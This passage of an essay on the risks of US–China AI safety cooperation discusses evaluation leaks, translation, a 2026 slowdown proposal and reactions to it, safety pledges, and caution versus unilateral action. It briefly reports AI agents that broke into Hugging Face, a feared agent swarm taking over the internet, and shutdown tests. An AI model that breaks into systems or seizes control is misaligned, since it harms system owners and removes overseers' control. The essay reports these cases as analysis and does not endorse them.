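Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against cooperating on the latter two. Evaluations are a difficult area because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how dangerous it could be, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers to many kinds of question, and some developers have since built that instruction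 into their models.

In the official US–China talks, agreeing on a definition of an AI incident would reveal almost nothing, but the planned exchange of testing methods falls in the more sensitive half of this ranking. The governments could lower the risk by not sharing their best elicitation methods.

Bucknall and colleagues don't estimate how large any of these leaks would be or weigh them against the benefits. All 22 authors worked at Western institutions, and a Chinese official might well rank the areas differently and object more to foreign inspectors in a data centre than to joint tests of a chatbot.

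There seems to be no public case in which a joint Chinese and foreign safety project clearly strengthened an army or a rival laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak would be hard to detect. Open research does spread quickly. In 2015, a team at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing published a new neural network design that greatly advanced the field. But that was ordinary AI research, so it is weak evidence about how much safety work leaks.

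A project's potential for harm depends on how much it adds to public knowledge. Another paper on a method that every developer already uses adds little. A researcher can also ask whether a company's product team would pay for the result. If it would, the project needs the same scrutiny as research meant to make AI more capable.

### First impressions and translation

People who introduce an unfamiliar idea to a country often choose the words that others will use for years. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, called this danger "lock in" and made it the main argument against promoting effective altruism widely in China in the organisation's 2018 guide. 80,000 Hours had experienced the problem at home, where many people still believed that its main advice was to earn a lot of money and give it away, even though it had repeatedly said otherwise. A mistake could do more harm in China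 because the authorities are wary of groups that seek change from below, and Todd considered a blacklisting nearly irreversible.

The first attempts at translation went badly. The Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" (有效利他主义) suggested great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology. One possible translation of "existential risk" (生存危机) differs by one character from the Chinese title of the zombie video game *Resident Evil* (生化危机). The English materials also covered the wrong subjects for China. Many encouraged readers to donate to charities in Africa, but giving abroad was much rarer in China than in the West.

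Todd proposed that people with a deep understanding of China write new materials from scratch. They might quote Mozi, a philosopher who taught concern for all people around 400 BCE, instead of the contemporary Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In the meantime, Todd suggested, foreigners should build a few strong relationships with Chinese experts. This is good advice, but a foreigner who quotes Mozi to make an imported idea look Chinese may sound contrived.

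The evidence for lock-in comes from one organisation's experience. Todd names no group that the Chinese authorities blacklisted for a badly chosen message and gives no figures for how many readers the translations put off. AI safety has since spread in China roughly as Todd recommended, mainly through Chinese scientists and a standards committee that used the existing word *anquan*. The word was easy to accept partly because it already covered political security, so the idea gained official support but also took on a meaning that most foreign safety researchers would reject.

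Smaller errors happen when journalists retell each other's stories. In September 2026 The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, quoted Gabriel Wagner of "Concordia University" in an article based on one in The Guardian. He is probably the Gabriel Wagner who writes Concordia AI's newsletter, in which case a reader would mistake the opinion of someone at a Beijing organisation for that of an independent academic.

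Translators can catch many misleading translations with little effort. One person translates a term into Chinese, and another, who hasn't seen the English, translates it back. If "altruism" comes back as "self-sacrifice", they can change the Chinese term before publication. It also helps to test a text on a few Chinese readers outside the field and to keep the original term beside the translation.

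### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. An extra year or two, he thought, would let researchers greatly reduce the danger. The plan had three steps:

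1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and to verify compliance.

Reece (2026) reports in *Pacing the frontier* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, who rarely agrees with Amodei, replied that he agreed this time and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk of xAI also gave his support.

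But in the same essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to stop Chinese companies from using such chips through data centres abroad. He warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world.

Beijing responded to Amodei's essay within two days. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to Castillo and Chan's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". As Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as if it were White House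 policy. But President Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown the day before, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei was an easy messenger to attack. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese open-weight models, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told the Global Times, and it already refused to serve Chinese-owned firms. Fudan University had published an analysis of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause, in which the company's warnings were treated as part of a long-term effort to build a "safety narrative". The essay also came at a bad time, a few days after American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models.

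The criticism of Dario Amodei's essay was more than propaganda. The Decoder, a Western outlet, had already used almost the same words about another of his essays in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. For a country that is behind, agreeing to a general slowdown can amount to agreeing to stay behind. That reading is hard to dispute when someone on the leading side calls for both a slowdown and chip controls in the same essay.

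Chinese officials have accepted the warning about loss of control when it comes from other people. TC260's third framework, which discusses AI that improves itself, came out in the week after the essay, and The News International quotes Wagner as saying that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common "than people might assume". However, no official Chinese text has endorsed a slowdown, even when Chinese scientists have warned about the dangers. Someone more neutral would probably have received a politer answer, but the request for a slowdown would still have failed.

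It also failed in Washington, where Amodei had no such disadvantage. Trump has argued that regulating AI would let China overtake America, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Better wording can't solve this problem, because each government reads what the other is told, and a promise to keep America's lead makes a slowdown easier to accept in Washington but harder to accept in Beijing.

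Lasting damage is hard to find. Former ambassador Cui Tiankai called for more dialogue on AI three days after the essay, and later that month the two governments agreed on regular talks and an incident channel. The main harm may be to Chinese scholars who privately favour a slowdown, since anyone who now says so in public risks sounding like a supporter of containment, but this is only a guess.

People who make such proposals could separate what they ask of everyone from what they want for their own country, and show a draft to Chinese colleagues first. They should not hide their support for chip controls, because hiding it would look worse when it came out. Starting with a step that binds the proposer also helps, which is why Amodei's offer to admit evaluators was the best part of the plan. A more modest request may also work. Before the September summit, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University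 thought that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, and that it would be enough for Trump and Xi to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

### False reassurance

A safety pledge can do harm if it takes the place of the work it promises. A company that signs one looks responsible, so officials, customers and journalists may ask fewer questions. Researchers who helped write the pledge may also be reluctant to say it has failed.

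Companies including Z.ai and several American signatories of the Seoul commitments have broken or weakened pledges. It is less clear whether these pledges made anyone less watchful. No study seems to have measured this, and the Future of Life Institute used the promises against the companies when it graded them. A pledge to do a specific task by a set date is more useful than a general one, because outsiders can see when a company misses the deadline.

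An accurate test can also mislead. A business that downloads DeepSeek V4 Pro but reads only the results of shutdown tests run with guardrails will think the model is safer than it is. Testers can prevent this by starting their reports with the results for the model without guardrails whenever a company plans to publish the weights.

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would offer stronger reassurance than most current tests, because they would see how a company trains its models as well as the finished product, and would report incidents. The idea comes partly from banking, where officials sometimes work inside the banks they supervise. But bank supervisors have legal powers, while a company that invites an evaluator can withdraw the invitation. Amodei wants governments to make the access compulsory, and his follow-up essay lists this among five principles for legislation, according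 to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No Chinese developer seems to have made a similar offer.

Analysts can also give false reassurance, or false alarm, about China as a whole. An invented example shows why both are dangerous. Suppose that a government must decide whether to slow its AI development, and that it values the possible results as follows:

| | The other government slows | The other government races |
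|---|---|---|
| **It slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

A government does best if both governments slow and worst if it slows alone. If q is the chance that the other government will slow, slowing is worth 4q and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so slowing is the better choice only if q is above two-thirds.

Suppose a government would slow AI development if it thought there was a 70% chance that China would slow too, but would race if it thought the chance was 60%. If the real chance is 70%, an analyst who exaggerates Chinese indifference to safety and persuades the government that it is 60% leads it to race when it would have slowed. If the real chance is 60%, an enthusiast who persuades the government that it is 70% causes the opposite mistake. The government slows, with a 40% chance of slowing alone. If that happens, it is unlikely to believe the next optimistic report, even if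 the report is correct.

Analysts can easily overclaim without writing anything false. The state security minister's September essay on American hacking models looks close to Western concerns, but *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the essay never mentioned human extinction and put deepfakes, influence operations and other threats to social stability first. An analyst could quote either part accurately and still mislead readers. Trump's argument about regulation similarly omits that Chinese AI companies already have more legal duties than American ones.

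A careful analyst reports what a Chinese document leaves out as well as what it contains. Evidence that officials worry about losing control of AI does not show that they would accept a slowdown. A careful analyst also writes down a rough probability so that readers can check it later.

### Caution and its costs

80,000 Hours advises people in this field to consult a good network and to avoid acting alone "even when you think it is justified". This is sensible as a general habit but would do harm as an absolute rule. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that independent action has done more good than harm, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues were unsure whether their own principle would have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War in 1971. Most colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have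 voted against leaking them.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others. They also concede that deference makes things worse in a group that is already too reluctant to act. That concession matters here because the pressures differ between countries. A scholar in Beijing is discouraged from speaking out by censorship, travel permits and an employer, while a foreign group with a new grant usually has reasons to announce something soon. The foreign group therefore needs the stricter safeguards. If the scholar in Beijing also waits for everyone's approval, useful warnings may never appear.

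Deferring to existing institutions has a similar weakness. It works well with a university ethics board or a journal that has a procedure for dangerous papers, but badly when the institution is the source of the problem, as a censor would be for a researcher who studies political refusals in chatbots.

Prudent people decide how cautious to be mostly by how hard a step would be to undo. They can hold a private meeting or circulate a draft translation without asking many others, because they can soon correct a mistake. Before they publish a dangerous method, name a Chinese source or start a public campaign, they ask colleagues who are free to disagree, including at least one who knows Chinese politics well. They also set a date for the decision, so that one person can't block the step by not replying.

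Waiting can sometimes cause harm that nobody can undo. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the model's weights. If a tester had found on the second day that such a model gave real help with a biological weapon, and had then spent a month consulting before acting, the weights would already have been public. The tester's best course would have been to warn the company privately that day, without describing the method to anyone else.
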